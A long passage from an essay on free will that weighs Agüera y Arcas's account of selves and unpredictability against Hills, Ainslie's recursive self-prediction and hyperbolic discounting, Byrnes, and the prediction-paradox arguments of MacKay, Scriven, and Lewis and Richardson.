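The most demanding way to be unpredictable is to model an opponent who is modelling you, as players of matching pennies do when they work out what the other player expects and then do something else. This requires a creature to be roughly as clever as its opponent and to imagine how it looks to that opponent. Agüera y Arcas thinks that *Portia* spiders do something like this, although he accepts that a spider might deceive its prey without understanding that it is doing so.

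All three sources of unpredictability also help creatures that cooperate. Randomness makes near-identical ants search different patches of ground, learning gives partners different skills, and modelling others lets each partner work out whom to ask. But only modelling a creature that is modelling oneself involves anything like a self. The moth's random fluttering may make it as hard to catch as a clever animal, but it gives the moth no better claim to free will than a tossed coin has.

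### Four ingredients and one decision

In Richard Linklater's film *Before Sunrise* (1995), two young travellers, Jesse and Céline, meet on a train and spend a night walking around Vienna. In the morning she has a train to catch and he has a flight home to America. They have fallen for each other, and Jesse could decide to miss his flight. Agüera y Arcas thinks free will combines theory of mind, randomness, dynamical instability and selection, and Jesse's decision involves all four.

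Jesse can consider the question only because he has theory of mind. He can guess what Céline is feeling, and use the same ability to guess what he would feel this evening, on the plane or on a bench in Vienna after her train has gone. The Jesse on the bench doesn't exist and perhaps never will, so Jesse has to imagine him much as he would imagine somebody else.

Randomness influences which futures he imagines. He might think of the bench, his empty wallet, or following Céline to Paris. Antikythera compares daydreaming to a random walk through associations and treats planning as a more directed version of the same thing.

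Dynamical instability is the tendency of small differences to grow into large ones, as in the weather. It lets a passing thought like "what if I stayed?" fill Jesse's mind, and it lets a decision to go home set his whole body moving towards the airport. If his brain damped out every faint signal, he could not steer himself by thinking. This instability also makes his movements hard to calculate from physics, because accidental disturbances can grow too.

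The search ends when Jesse selects a future. He sees that missing the flight would leave him alone, anxious and broke, so he stops exploring that future and works out how to get to the airport. AlphaGo similarly discarded unpromising lines of play, but it evaluated positions by its chance of winning, whereas Jesse judges futures by how much they appeal to the person he thinks he is.

Dennett's two-stage model combines randomness and selection. Agüera y Arcas adds dynamical instability, to explain how something as faint as a thought can move a body, and the self-model, which in his view is why the decision belongs to Jesse.

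The account explains why freedom comes in degrees. A drunk man has an unreliable model of himself, a prisoner has few futures worth imagining, and someone with delusions predicts the world badly. Most people would agree that each of them is less free. A reflex is not free at all, because it involves no modelling of oneself.

Agüera y Arcas also responds to Schopenhauer's remark that a person can do what he wills but cannot will what he wills. A man who finds blue cheese disgusting can decide to try it with an open mind, discover that he likes it, and so want it in future. Compatibilists reply to Galen Strawson that people make themselves gradually, and this is a small example, though the man did not create the open-mindedness that led him to try the cheese.

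### An arms race between brains

Agüera y Arcas thinks evolution pushed some animals towards this kind of mind. An ape who is slightly better than the others at modelling her companions will find it easier to win allies and raise young, so she will tend to leave more descendants. They inherit her ability, which makes them harder for the other apes to predict. Those apes then gain more from bigger brains, and the process repeats.

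The amount to keep track of grows quickly. A girl with twenty classmates has twenty relationships of her own. If she also wants to know how each classmate gets on with the other nineteen and with her, she has 20 × 20 = 400 more things to remember. Keeping track of what each classmate thinks about those relationships would add thousands more.

Agüera y Arcas builds on a suggestion that the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey made in 1976, after several months watching gorillas in Rwanda. The gorillas had plenty of food and few predators, and they seemed to do little except eat, sleep and play. Humphrey asked why such an animal would need a large brain that uses so much energy. He answered that apes depend on knowledge they can acquire only in a community, and that their intelligence serves mainly to hold the community together.

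In the 1990s the psychologist Robin Dunbar tested a related idea, the social brain hypothesis, by comparing species. He found that primates living in larger groups have a larger share of their brain in the neocortex, the outer layer, which is especially large in humans. The neocortex also increases more steeply with group size in apes than in monkeys. Dunbar suggests this is because apes model one another at a higher order, which takes more brain for each companion.

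Later comparisons have made the link look weaker. In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size while several measures of social life did not. Fruit-eaters, for example, tend to have larger brains than leaf-eaters. That same year, Lauren Powell and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on which set of brain and behaviour measurements researchers used. Defenders of the social brain hypothesis can reply that whole-brain size is a crude measure of neocortex size, and that a rich diet may allow a species to have a big brain without explaining why it needs one. These replies are reasonable, but they mean that a correlation between brain size and group size can't settle the matter.

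Octopuses are another difficulty, because they are clever but mostly solitary. Agüera y Arcas suggests that they need to model their predators and prey, and speculates that an octopus's eight arms may have had to learn to predict one another. The first suggestion is plausible, but it stretches "social" to cover any animal that hunts or hides.

It is also unclear how much of the pressure came from outwitting others. In a talk reported in Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025), Agüera y Arcas emphasised cooperation, and said that people manage things like organ transplants only by specialising and modelling each other. Partners who divide up their work need to be fairly easy to read, so cooperation would favour predicting others well but not being hard to predict. Even if the arms race happened exactly as he describes, it would explain why apes became good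 at modelling other apes, but he would still need to show that they turned this ability on themselves and used it to choose.

### Other accounts of where the self comes from

In *Neurocognitive free will*, the psychologist Thomas Hills (2019) reaches a similar view of free will without starting from other minds. He argues that it depends on being able to draw on unpredictability when it is useful, adjust the amount to suit one's goals, search memory for options and compare them, and consciously construct a self while doing so. In one of his examples, a woman making coffee discovers that there is no milk. She can keep the goal of having coffee while letting her thoughts range more widely over ways to reach it, such as going to the shop or drinking it black. In deciding, she draws on her past and forms a view of what sort of person she is.

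Hills traces the self-model to planning rather than to modelling others. A brain can plan an action by activating much of the machinery for it without carrying it out. But an animal that confuses what it has imagined with what it has done will end up with false memories or delusions, so it needs to represent which self is the actual one. A solitary animal that plans could therefore develop a self-model. If Hills is right, selves don't originate in modelling others, though modelling others may have made the human self richer.

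Hills also thinks that the "free" and the "will" in "free will" are in tension. A person who considers only what fits her settled character has plenty of will but little freedom, while someone whose thoughts are entirely random has plenty of freedom but little will. Agüera y Arcas treats randomness as an ingredient of free will and says less about the damage too much of it would do.

The psychologist Wolfgang Prinz agrees with Agüera y Arcas that the self has social origins. But while Agüera y Arcas's account suggests that a child would find herself in her model of other people, Prinz's *Open Minds* (2012) says she becomes an agent because other people already treat her as one. Parents treat a baby as someone with wishes long before she can think of herself that way. They imitate her gestures, ask whether she wants the ball, and later hold her to account for what she did on purpose. She learns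 to see herself as they see her, and so acquires a will of her own. The two accounts make different predictions about a child who could watch others freely but whom nobody ever treated as having intentions. It would be unethical to run that experiment, and in ordinary families the two processes happen together.

The neuroscientist Chris Frith is more concerned with the experience of being in control. He argues that it gives us a poor picture of how our brains produce actions, but that it matters greatly in our relations with other people. It lets us tell each other which of our acts were deliberate, feel regret, and hold one another responsible, all of which helps groups cooperate. This could be true even if the experience played no part in producing the act. Agüera y Arcas needs a stronger claim, because on his account modelling oneself is part of how a person chooses.

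### Whether the randomness has to be real

Agüera y Arcas argues that no physicist could predict where Jesse will be in six months. If errors in a forecast of Jesse's body grow tenfold every second, a physicist who wants to predict his position *t* seconds ahead to within a metre must know the present positions of his particles to within 10⁻ᵗ metres. For a forecast 35 seconds ahead, the required precision is finer than the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, which Agüera y Arcas takes to be a hard limit on how precisely anything has a position. He adds that experiments have shown that the randomness in nature is real and not produced by a hidden mechanism.

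The calculation is a good reason to give up on using physics to predict what Jesse will do, but it doesn't show that he has more than one possible future. Many physicists expect the Planck length to be a limit of some kind, but no experiment has probed lengths anywhere near it.

The claim about experiments is too strong. Agüera y Arcas cites the physicist John Bell's 1964 theorem, which shows that hidden properties cannot explain all the predictions of quantum mechanics if they influence only what is near them. The theorem does not rule out theories in which hidden properties affect each other instantly at a distance. David Bohm proposed such a theory in 1952. In it, particles always have definite positions and move deterministically, and it makes the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics.

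The many-worlds interpretation is also deterministic. It holds that every possible result of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality, so the whole set of branches has only one possible future. Agüera y Arcas concedes in a note that this interpretation is deterministic, but says that we would still be uncertain which branch we were in. For someone in a branch, the result is effectively random, since nothing about the past could tell her which one she would see.

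Planning doesn't seem to need real randomness. Dennett made this point about his own model, and Hills agrees that the source of the noise may not matter for exploring or for outwitting opponents, unless the opponent is Laplace's all-knowing intelligence. An apparent exception is Agüera y Arcas's claim that random behaviour protects an animal even from an opponent who can see its entire internal state. A seeded generator wouldn't give that protection, because the opponent could read the seed. The animal would need fresh noise, but the jostling of molecules around it would be enough if the opponent hadn't measured them. Quantum randomness would be necessary only against a predictor that could measure everything, and no such predictor exists.

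Agüera y Arcas has since taken a safer position. He said in an interview with Crockett (2025), *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?*, that free will doesn't need quantum indeterminacy. The indeterminacy that matters is in a person's model of herself, which, like any model, has to leave things out. For example, a passenger choosing a meal for next week's flight has to imagine herself on the plane and guess what she'll want, and she can't work out the answer from her own neurons.

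No discovery about physics would refute this version, but it gives up the book's argument that people really could have acted otherwise, which Agüera y Arcas bases on the randomness of living things. If the only indeterminacy is in the self-model, van Inwagen's consequence argument applies to his view as it does to other compatibilist views, and he has to adopt one of the compatibilIsts' replies.

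### Whether freedom depends on who is watching

The story of the wasp seems to make agency depend on the observer. If Ann stops being an agent for anyone who can predict her, she might be free to a stranger but unfree to a scientist with a good enough model of her brain. She could even lose her freedom because someone far away got a computer fast enough to predict her.

Agüera y Arcas accepts much of this. He denies that there is any "view from nowhere" that could settle who is really an agent, and compares this to the physicist Carlo Rovelli's relational interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which events themselves depend on a point of view. He also imagines a vast model trained on the brain activity of billions of people, to which a human being might look like a mixture of routine and noise. He considers whether it could settle whether one patient's several personalities are real, and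 concludes that its answer would be just another opinion.

The comparison with physics gives Agüera y Arcas's view little support. Even if Rovelli is right about particles, it doesn't follow that freedom depends on a point of view, and Agüera y Arcas himself says that thinking doesn't rely on quantum effects. A court also has to give everyone the same answer about whether a defendant acted freely.

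Agüera y Arcas's own account suggests a better reply. Jesse has theory of mind, randomness, instability and selection whoever is watching, so being able to predict him would change only how he seemed. At the end of the film, Jesse and Céline agree to meet on the same platform in six months, the kind of plan that people made before mobile phones and that often worked. Agüera y Arcas attributes the ability to predict each other so far ahead to the same mutual modelling that makes the couple free, so he can't consistently hold that being predictable to someone removes freedom.

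Whether a prediction counts against free will depends on how the observer makes it. Fabre could predict what his wasp would do without considering what she wanted, because he knew her fixed routine. Céline expects Jesse on the platform because she has thought about what he wants and what he believes about her, and she is counting on him to plan the journey. Her prediction relies on his choosing, so it is no reason to deny that he chooses. But if Agüera y Arcas gives this answer, being hard to predict is no longer part of what makes Jesse free, and is instead a common side effect of having the kind of mind that makes him free.

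### Whether the self-model does anything

Perhaps a person's model of herself only describes her choices after something else has made them. Some of the best evidence for this comes from patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. In one experiment, the left half of a patient's brain saw a chicken claw and the right half saw a snowy scene. He had to pick a matching picture with each hand. His right hand, which the left half controls, picked a chicken, and his left hand picked a shovel. When the experimenters asked why, he answered at once that the chicken went with the claw, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The left half of his brain, which controls speech, had not seen the snow. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and his colleagues call this tendency to supply an explanation "the interpreter".

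People with intact brains do something similar. In 2005 the psychologist Petter Johansson and his colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. In three of the fifteen trials, the researchers used sleight of hand to give people the face they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. When people had two seconds to look at each pair, they detected only 13% of the swaps. With unlimited time and very different faces, the figure rose to 27%. Their reasons for choices they hadn't made were hardly distinguishable from their reasons for real ones.

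Agüera y Arcas replies that the interpreter is predicting, as the brain always does. It predicts, among other things, the person it belongs to, and the story it settles on affects what she does next. In the face experiment, people later became more likely to prefer the swapped face. Before Sweden's 2010 election, Johansson's team secretly altered people's answers to a political questionnaire so that they appeared to support the other side. Up to 48% were then willing to consider switching, whereas polls had identified only about one in ten Swedes as potential swing voters.

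These results suggest that a person's beliefs about herself can change her behaviour. However, they are awkward evidence for free will because the experimenters had planted those beliefs. Agüera y Arcas accepts that the self can be manipulated in this way, but he thinks we would be less free if we could not revise the stories we tell about ourselves.

Hills cites experiments in which psychologists asked people to produce random sequences of numbers while remembering an ever-changing series of letters. The extra task made their sequences more predictable, as did time pressure and damage to brain areas involved in conscious control. Hills concludes that conscious effort influences how unpredictable we are, so it does more than interpret what the rest of the brain has already done.

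This is a good argument that effort matters, but effort is different from a self-model. Remembering letters might use up the memory a person needs to avoid repeating her recent numbers. Hills also points to patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. They have trouble imagining future events and report a weaker sense of self, as his theory predicts. But the damage impairs their memory in general, so we can't tell from these patients what losing only the self-model would do.

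The sceptic's evidence has a similar gap. The patient with the shovel and the people with the swapped photographs were all explaining choices after the fact. A person can be wrong about their reasons and still have imagined two futures, compared them and acted on the comparison.

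## Long-term plans as predictions of one's own choices

In *'Free Will' as Recursive Self-Prediction*, the psychiatrist George Ainslie (2009) argues that people keep to long-term plans by treating each choice as evidence of what they will do in similar cases later. A dieter who eats one piece of chocolate gains no measurable weight, but she loses some confidence that she will stick to the diet, and so has less reason to refuse the next piece. Ainslie calls this recursive self-prediction, because her forecast of her own behaviour helps to determine that behaviour.

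### Why good intentions fail

Ainslie starts from the way people and other animals value a reward they have to wait for. Economists traditionally assume exponential discounting, in which a reward loses the same percentage of its value for every day of delay. Ainslie cites experiments in which a hyperbolic curve fits the choices of people and animals better. The usual formula is

value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

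where k measures how impatient the chooser is.

Suppose k is 1 when we measure delay in days, and a woman can have either a reward of 5 now or 10 in a day and a half. The smaller reward is worth 5 to her and the larger is worth 10/2.5 = 4, so she takes the smaller. Three days earlier she would have preferred the larger, which was then worth 10/5.5 = 1.82, while the smaller was worth 5/4 = 1.25. She has changed her mind without learning anything new. Ainslie compares this to walking towards a low building with a taller one behind it. The tall building looks taller from far away, but the low one looks taller close up.

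Exponential discounting never produces this reversal. If a wait of a day and a half always cuts a reward's value to 40%, the larger reward is worth 80% as much as the smaller one, whether the woman chooses on the spot or three days ahead.

### Choosing a whole series at once

Now suppose the woman will face the same choice every three days and considers the next four choices together. The table shows each reward's value to her today.

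| Choice | Smaller reward | Larger reward |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 5.000 | 4.000 |
| In 3 days | 1.250 | 1.818 |
| In 6 days | 0.714 | 1.176 |
| In 9 days | 0.500 | 0.870 |
| Total | 7.464 | 7.864 |

Taking the larger reward every time is now worth more to her (7.86 against 7.46), although she is just as impatient as before. Psychologists call this effect bundling. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* points out that it has the same source as the reversal. The larger reward is worth more to her in every comparison that is still some way off, and together these advantages outweigh its disadvantage today. Bundling would make no difference to an exponential discounter, because the larger reward would be worth four-fifths of the smaller one in every row.

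The table leaves out the woman's most tempting option, which is to take the smaller reward today and the larger one on the other three occasions, for a total value of 5 + 3.86 = 8.86. She has a reason to resist only if she thinks that today's choice affects the later ones. By resisting, she gives up 1 today, and taking the larger rewards on the other three occasions would gain her 1.40. So she should resist only if giving in today would lower her chance of taking those larger rewards by more than 1/1.40, or about 71 percentage points. A longer series would lower this threshold, because she would gain more by taking the larger rewards later.

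Ainslie compares her situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. Here the players are the same woman on different days. She can't take revenge on herself for last week's lapse, but her loss of confidence has much the same effect, because once she expects to give in next time, she has little confidence left to protect by holding out now.

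A dieter's forecast of her own choices can change while she is making up her mind. When offered cake, she may guess that she will refuse it, which raises her hopes for the diet and gives her more to lose by eating the cake. Then she thinks of an excuse to eat it, but suspects that she will later see doing so as a lapse, and her hopes fall. Ainslie thinks that when her motives are closely balanced, this feedback can matter more than any motive she started with.

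A single observation about oneself can change a habit. David Premack, the psychologist who studied theory of mind in chimpanzees, described a father who left his children waiting in the rain while he went for a pack of cigarettes. When the father noticed what this meant about his character, he immediately gave up smoking.

Ainslie also adapts a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A director casts a mediocre actor as a man who is about to go down a terrifying toboggan run. The actor can't fake the fear, so he wants to commit himself to doing the run after the scene. But he knows he won't need the run once the scene is over, and if he expects to back out, he won't be frightened. Ainslie's solution is that the actor stakes his belief in his own future resolutions. If he backs out, he will find it harder to trust himself the next time he has to face a fear. Ainslie allows that many people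 would treat a toboggan run as a special case, so the actor may have to stake his resolutions about major fears in general.

Ainslie thinks the same process produces the experience of free will. A person can't predict her choice from her motives, because her guesses about the choice keep changing those motives. She also feels, correctly, that she is taking part in the decision, because her guesses help produce it. All this could happen in a deterministic world, where the causes of her choice existed before she was born but led to it partly through her own thinking.

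For Ainslie, unpredictability is necessary but not sufficient for the experience of freedom. He admits that people experience many quite predictable choices as free, and he explains this by their belief that those choices depend on self-prediction. He also suggests that his mechanism creates what Robert Kane calls self-forming actions. Kane could not accept this, because he requires that the past not determine those actions.

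### Experiments on bundling

Ainslie and John Monterosso found in 2003 that rats were more willing to wait for a larger amount of sugar water when one choice determined a whole series of rewards. Rats presumably don't make resolutions, so the result is better evidence for the arithmetic of bundling than for self-prediction.

*Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* describes two experiments that compared three groups of people. One group chose freely on each occasion, and another made a single choice that bound them for the whole series. The third group, whose condition is closest to Ainslie's theory, could also choose freely, but the experimenters suggested to them that their present choice would predict their later ones. In Kirby and Guastello's 2001 experiment, this suggestion made people significantly more patient about pizza but not about money. In a 2010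 experiment by Andre Hofmeyr and colleagues, it made smokers more patient about money, but not non-smokers, who were more patient to begin with.

Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues later sharply criticised both experiments in *Do People Bundle Sequences of Choices?* (2018). They point out that Kirby and Guastello promised participants later choices that never took place. Kirby and Guastello also stated their hypothesis to the third group as fact, so people in that group may have tried to behave as the experimenters seemed to expect. Hofmeyr's team based its offers on participants' earlier answers, which gave participants a reason to answer strategically.

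Ainslie and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which 230 students each made 70 choices, for real money, between one amount and a larger amount 28 days later. Some saw one pair of payments at a time, while others saw two or three pairs side by side, dated five weeks apart. The researchers estimated that exponential discounting, which keeps preferences consistent over time, described 29.5% of choices between single pairs. The figure rose to 73.7% when students saw three pairs and could choose differently in each, but it was about 24 points lower for two pairs. These estimates are rough, since the 95% confidence interval for the 44-point rise runs from about 7 to 82 points.

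A bundle usually contains more money than a single reward, and people tend to be more patient about large sums. To control for this, Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, kept the totals the same and varied the number of instalments. They asked 252 people to choose between a hypothetical total of $500 starting at once and $1,000 starting later. On average, people would wait 266 days for the larger sum as a single payment, 443 days for each of three instalments, and 715 days for each of nine. The hyperbolic formula predicted these increases fairly well.

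Neither experiment shows that people bundle by predicting their own choices. The students decided every payment on one screen, and Stein and Madden's participants made one choice for each whole series of instalments, so nobody had to predict what they would do a month later. These experiments make it likely that adding up delayed rewards favours patience, but Ainslie's account also requires people to treat one free choice as evidence about the next.

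Khan and Dhar (2007), in *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, found that people often do the opposite. They offered 80 students a free weekend film rental, with a choice between fun but forgettable films and more demanding but more enriching ones. Of the students who expected only one choice, 57.5% picked a fun film, compared with 80% of those who knew they would choose again the following week. Khan and Dhar explain that people expected to pick something worthwhile next time, so they felt less guilty about indulging themselves now. In another experiment, people were too optimistic about their own later choices. The woman in the worked example reasons the same way when she takes 5 today because she is sure she will wait on the other three occasions.

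This result is compatible with Ainslie's theory, because a series protects a person only if she thinks today's choice predicts the later ones. But the theory then risks explaining any result, since researchers could say that people who become more patient have bundled their choices and that those who become less patient have found an excuse. A proper test would measure beforehand how strongly each person believes that one choice predicts the next. Ainslie doubts that a direct test is possible, because someone who knows she is in an experiment can treat it as an exception to her usual rules.

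Bulley and Schacter (2022) object that Ainslie leaves the mental mechanism vague. People don't consistently think through their temptations as moves in a game, and Ainslie accepts that the bargaining could happen without awareness or even without explicit representation. If so, willpower might not need much of a self-model. A man who has learned to feel uneasy when he breaks a run of good days could behave as the theory predicts without picturing his future self.

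### Whether planning requires theory of mind

Ainslie's theory does not require other people. In *Recursive Self-Prediction*, he says that foresight and hyperbolic discounting are enough to explain how higher mental processes develop. Someone who had never met another person could still bargain with his future selves over how to ration his food. Agüera y Arcas disagrees. According to Antikythera, planning for one's own future is necessarily a theory-of-mind exercise, a way of cooperating with one's future self, and without theory of mind nobody could imagine what they would experience in other circumstances.

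One could test this by impairing people's theory of mind and seeing whether their planning suffers. Alexander Soutschek and colleagues came close in 2016, when they used magnetic pulses to disrupt the temporoparietal junction, a region towards the back and side of the brain that helps people take a perspective other than their own. Volunteers became less willing to wait for larger rewards, less generous to other people, and worse at a test of perspective-taking. This gives Agüera y Arcas some support, since it suggests that patience depends on an ability we also use to understand others.

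But disrupting the temporoparietal junction may make people less patient by directly impairing their thinking about the future, rather than through theory of mind. In 2020, Soutschek and other colleagues disrupted it on the right side and again found that people became less patient, particularly about long delays. The disruption also reduced their processing of future events compared with past ones in a task about mental time travel.

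Brain imaging also can't show whether planning depends on theory of mind or the reverse. In 2009 Nathan Spreng and colleagues combined the results of many scanning studies and found that remembering one's past, imagining one's future and working out what others think all activate much the same network. One would expect this overlap if planning used theory of mind, but also if theory of mind used memory and imagination, or if both relied on some third ability, such as picturing a scene that is not in front of you.

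Shayna Rosenbaum and colleagues (2007) tested whether theory of mind depends on episodic memory, the ability to recall particular events from one's own life. They studied two men, K.C. and M.L., whose brain injuries had severely damaged this ability. K.C. also couldn't imagine his personal future. Both men still did as well as healthy people on a range of theory-of-mind tests. So adults can understand other minds without being able to recall events from their own past, although both men had learned to understand other minds long before they were injured.

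Agüera y Arcas claims that planning needs theory of mind. The cases of K.C. and M.L. show that theory of mind doesn't need episodic memory. People sometimes treat this as evidence against him, but it concerns the opposite dependence. A patient who could plan well but couldn't understand other people would be a much more serious problem for his claim.

A 2012 study of K.C. by Donna Kwan, Rosenbaum and colleagues is more relevant to planning. They asked him to choose between smaller amounts of money now and larger amounts later. His choices were consistent, and he discounted delayed money at a rate within the normal range. He could therefore make some patient choices without imagining himself in the future, perhaps because he still knew in general terms what money is good for. This doesn't show that he could have planned a holiday.

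Many autistic people find theory-of-mind tasks difficult, so studying them can help test whether difficulty modelling other people comes with difficulty imagining one's own future. In 2010 Sophie Lind and Dermot Bowler found that a group of autistic adults had more trouble than a comparison group in imagining specific future events. But the autistic group also had more trouble remembering specific past events, so poor memory could explain the result.

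Pigeons are also a problem for Agüera y Arcas. In a 1974 experiment described by Ainslie and colleagues, pigeons were more likely to choose a larger, later reward if choosing it early kept them from being offered the smaller one when it was close. A pigeon can therefore act in a way that stops it from giving in to temptation later. Agüera y Arcas could reply that the birds learned this by trial and error and weren't really planning. That would be fair, but it would limit his claim to imaginative plans, such as Jesse's decision about the flight. Even for those plans, the evidence that planning and theory of mind overlap in humans is much stronger than the evidence that they are "necessarily" connected.

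### Whether the feeling of will is a mistake

Ainslie thinks self-prediction changes what people do, but other writers think it explains only why people feel in charge. Guy Claxton's *Whodunnit?* (1999) argues that intentions and actions arise together in a brain that can anticipate the results of its own activity. Some of these predictions become conscious, and the self mistakes them for commands. For example, a man in bed thinks "I'm getting up now" and then gets up. On Claxton's view, the thought was a forecast of what his brain was already about to do.

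Claxton explains self-control in the same way. He thinks predictions are most likely to become conscious in people with many conflicting goals, because they need longer to work out what a situation means for them. A person feels that she has controlled herself when she correctly predicts that she will act on a long-term or less likely goal instead of a competing one. A dieter who thinks "I'm going to refuse" and then does so has predicted correctly, but she believes that the thought controlled her appetite.

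Ainslie and Claxton would therefore expect different results if someone changed only the dieter's forecast. For Ainslie, making her more confident that she will refuse gives her more to lose, so she should refuse more often. For Claxton, the forecast is only a by-product, so changing it should make no difference. The smokers became more patient after hearing that one choice predicts the next, which supports Ainslie, but only weakly because the experiment had faults. The Swedish voters became open to switching sides after researchers altered their answers, which also suggests that beliefs about oneself can affect later choices. But Claxton could accept that some predictions affect behaviour and still deny that most do.

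The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *The Active Self* that the feeling of will comes from surprise. In his account, the brain constantly tries to predict what will happen next. It can learn to predict a rock almost perfectly. It can't predict individual specks of static on a television, but it soon stops paying attention to them. A live mouse's movements hold our attention and keep surprising us. Byrnes thinks the brain treats this surprise as a property of the mouse, much as we treat funniness as a property of a joke. He calls this imagined property "vitalistic force".

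We can often predict where such a creature will end up but not how it will get there. For example, someone watching a man reach for his coffee can't foresee each movement of his hand, but expects him to drink. Byrnes thinks we describe this pattern by saying the man *wants* the coffee. A toddler learns the pattern from people and animals and then finds it in her own mind. She thinks of something appealing, has ideas for getting it that she could not have predicted, and often ends up with it. Her brain explains this by representing something inside her that wants things and makes decisions, which Byrnes calls the Active Self.

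Byrnes therefore agrees with Agüera y Arcas that we come to understand ourselves through concepts we first apply to others. But he draws a very different conclusion, because he thinks neither vitalistic force nor the Active Self corresponds to anything in the world. He uses this view to explain why determinism seems to threaten free will. We can be surprised by a complicated clock and still believe that its gears determine everything it does, because we attribute our surprise to our own ignorance. But we think of the Active Self as unpredictable in itself, so we can't imagine a mechanism that determines what it does.

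This is a plausible explanation of the intuition, and it helps explain why people find compatibilism hard to believe. But Byrnes goes too far when he says that the distinction between things with and without vitalistic force corresponds to no real difference. The mouse, unlike the television static, has goals and a brain that pursues them. The observer's brain may be wrong to treat unpredictability as part of the mouse's nature, but it has still detected an important difference between the two.

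Byrnes's remarks on free will are closer to Ainslie's view than this suggests. He says that any prediction of a person's decision from the laws of physics would have to include her thinking it over, so determinism wouldn't bypass her choice. They disagree about what she notices when she feels that she is deciding. Ainslie calls the feeling "the accurate introspection of a discrete natural process", whereas Byrnes thinks she is picturing a decider that doesn't exist. Both could be partly right about the father who gave up smoking. He may have been wrong to picture an inner self taking charge, but if Ainslie is right, what he noticed about himself still changed what he did.

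## Proofs about predicting someone who learns the prediction

Predicting your own behaviour can change what you do, and so can hearing someone else's prediction. Suppose a scientist tells a woman that she is about to order tea, and she orders coffee to annoy him. His prediction might have been right if he had kept quiet. From about 1950, several philosophers and scientists tried to use this observation to prove that some choices are impossible to predict. Some of them thought such a proof would help explain free will.

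### MacKay: a forecast she need not believe

The British physicist Donald MacKay published the best-known argument of this kind in 1960. He assumed for the sake of argument that the brain is as mechanical as a clock, and that any change in a person's beliefs involves some change in her brain. He asked whether a woman would be right to believe the forecast of a scientist who could work out everything her brain would do in the next hour, including whether she would choose porridge or prunes for breakfast.

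Suppose the scientist describes what her brain will do if she never hears from him. Believing him would change her brain and make the description wrong. He could instead describe what her brain will do if she believes him. That forecast is correct if she believes it but incorrect if she doesn't, so she would make no mistake by rejecting it. There is therefore no complete forecast that she would be correct to believe whether or not she believed it, which is why MacKay called her choice "logically indeterminate".

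An astronomer's forecast of an eclipse, by contrast, comes true whatever the woman thinks of it, so she would be wrong to reject it. MacKay thought the same was true of sneezes and blinks, and suggested that this distinguishes involuntary actions from voluntary ones.

This suggestion goes too far, because a forecast of an action can be much less detailed than a forecast of a brain. If a friend tells the honest woman that she will return the wallet, his prediction is correct whether or not she believes it, and she still returns the wallet voluntarily.

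MacKay's argument also doesn't show that there is no fact about what the woman will have for breakfast. "Ann is not thinking about elephants" can be true until somebody says it to Ann, who can't believe it without making it false. Similarly, the scientist's forecast can be true as long as he keeps it to himself.

### Scriven's proof and the race to finish

Karl Popper (1950) had already looked for limits on prediction by treating the predictor as a physical machine. A machine that prints a complete account of its own state changes that state by printing, so the account is always out of date. Popper also used Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent system of rules able to express ordinary arithmetic leaves some statements undecided to argue that a machine cannot always predict how it will later answer questions about itself. One reply is that a machine could refuse all such questions, and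 its answers would then be very easy to predict. Popper concluded that even classical physics is indeterministic, but his critics generally think he showed only that determinism differs from predictability. His limits apply to complete self-prediction, and some mathematical models contain agents that correctly predict their own choices.

In Popper's argument, nobody is trying to defeat the predictor. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, considered a person who is. His proof has three conditions:

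- The chooser is rational and has at least two options.
- She gains more by proving the predictor wrong than she could lose by taking a worse option.
- She knows everything the predictor knows about her, and has time to work out what it implies.

Suppose one box contains £10 and another £8, and she gets a bonus of £3 if she takes the box the predictor did not expect. If the predictor's information implied that she would take the £10, she could work this out too and take the £8 box, and get £11. If it implied that she would take the £8, she would take the £10 box and get £13. Either way the conclusion would be false, so true information cannot imply a definite choice.

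The predictor in this proof fails even though he keeps his prediction secret. As Scriven put it, "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." He added that the chooser could be a computer, since it is easy to program one to do the opposite of whatever it calculates the predictor expects. He concluded that if determinism is true, we can explain every choice afterwards but cannot predict every choice in advance.

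In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson found that the proof has a hidden premise, which is that the predictor and the chooser can both finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the chooser will do, and part of what she will do is work out what he will conclude. The more she calculates, the more he has to calculate to predict her, and vice versa.

If the predictor has enough computing power to finish his calculation and the chooser doesn't have enough to finish hers, she has to act without knowing his forecast, and he can be right. If she has more computing power than he does, he is still calculating when she acts, and can only guess. So a chooser with enough computing power could escape any given predictor, but a predictor with still more could catch her. Scriven needed a single chooser who would escape every possible predictor. Lewis and Richardson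 also considered giving her unlimited time, but if the predictor had unlimited time too, neither would ever finish.

Their reply seems right, and it turns Scriven's proof into a result about unpredictability relative to an observer. It also fits the arms race that Agüera y Arcas describes, in which an ape stays hard to predict only until the others catch up with her.

### When an announced forecast can come true

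There is no race to finish if the predictor has to announce his forecast well before the choice. A counterpredictive agent, which receives a forecast of its action and then does something else, hardly needs to calculate. For example, an engineer could build a lamp that comes on if someone types the forecast "off" and stays off if someone types "on".

Let *f* be the forecast, with 1 for "on" and 0 for "off". The lamp does the opposite, 1 − *f*, so a correct forecast requires *f* = 1 − *f*. The only solution is one half, but the lamp can only be on or off. Announcing a probability would not help the predictor, since the engineer could make the lamp stay off whenever the announced chance of "on" is at least 50% and come on otherwise.

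Forecasts about large groups are often easier, because the share of people who do something can take values between 0 and 1. Suppose a newspaper predicts what share of a town will go to the beach on Sunday, and some people stay at home if they expect a crowd. If the newspaper publishes the share *f*, the share who actually go is

0.7 − 0.4*f*

If the newspaper predicts 70%, only 42% go. If it predicts 42%, about 53% go. But a forecast of 50% comes true, because 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

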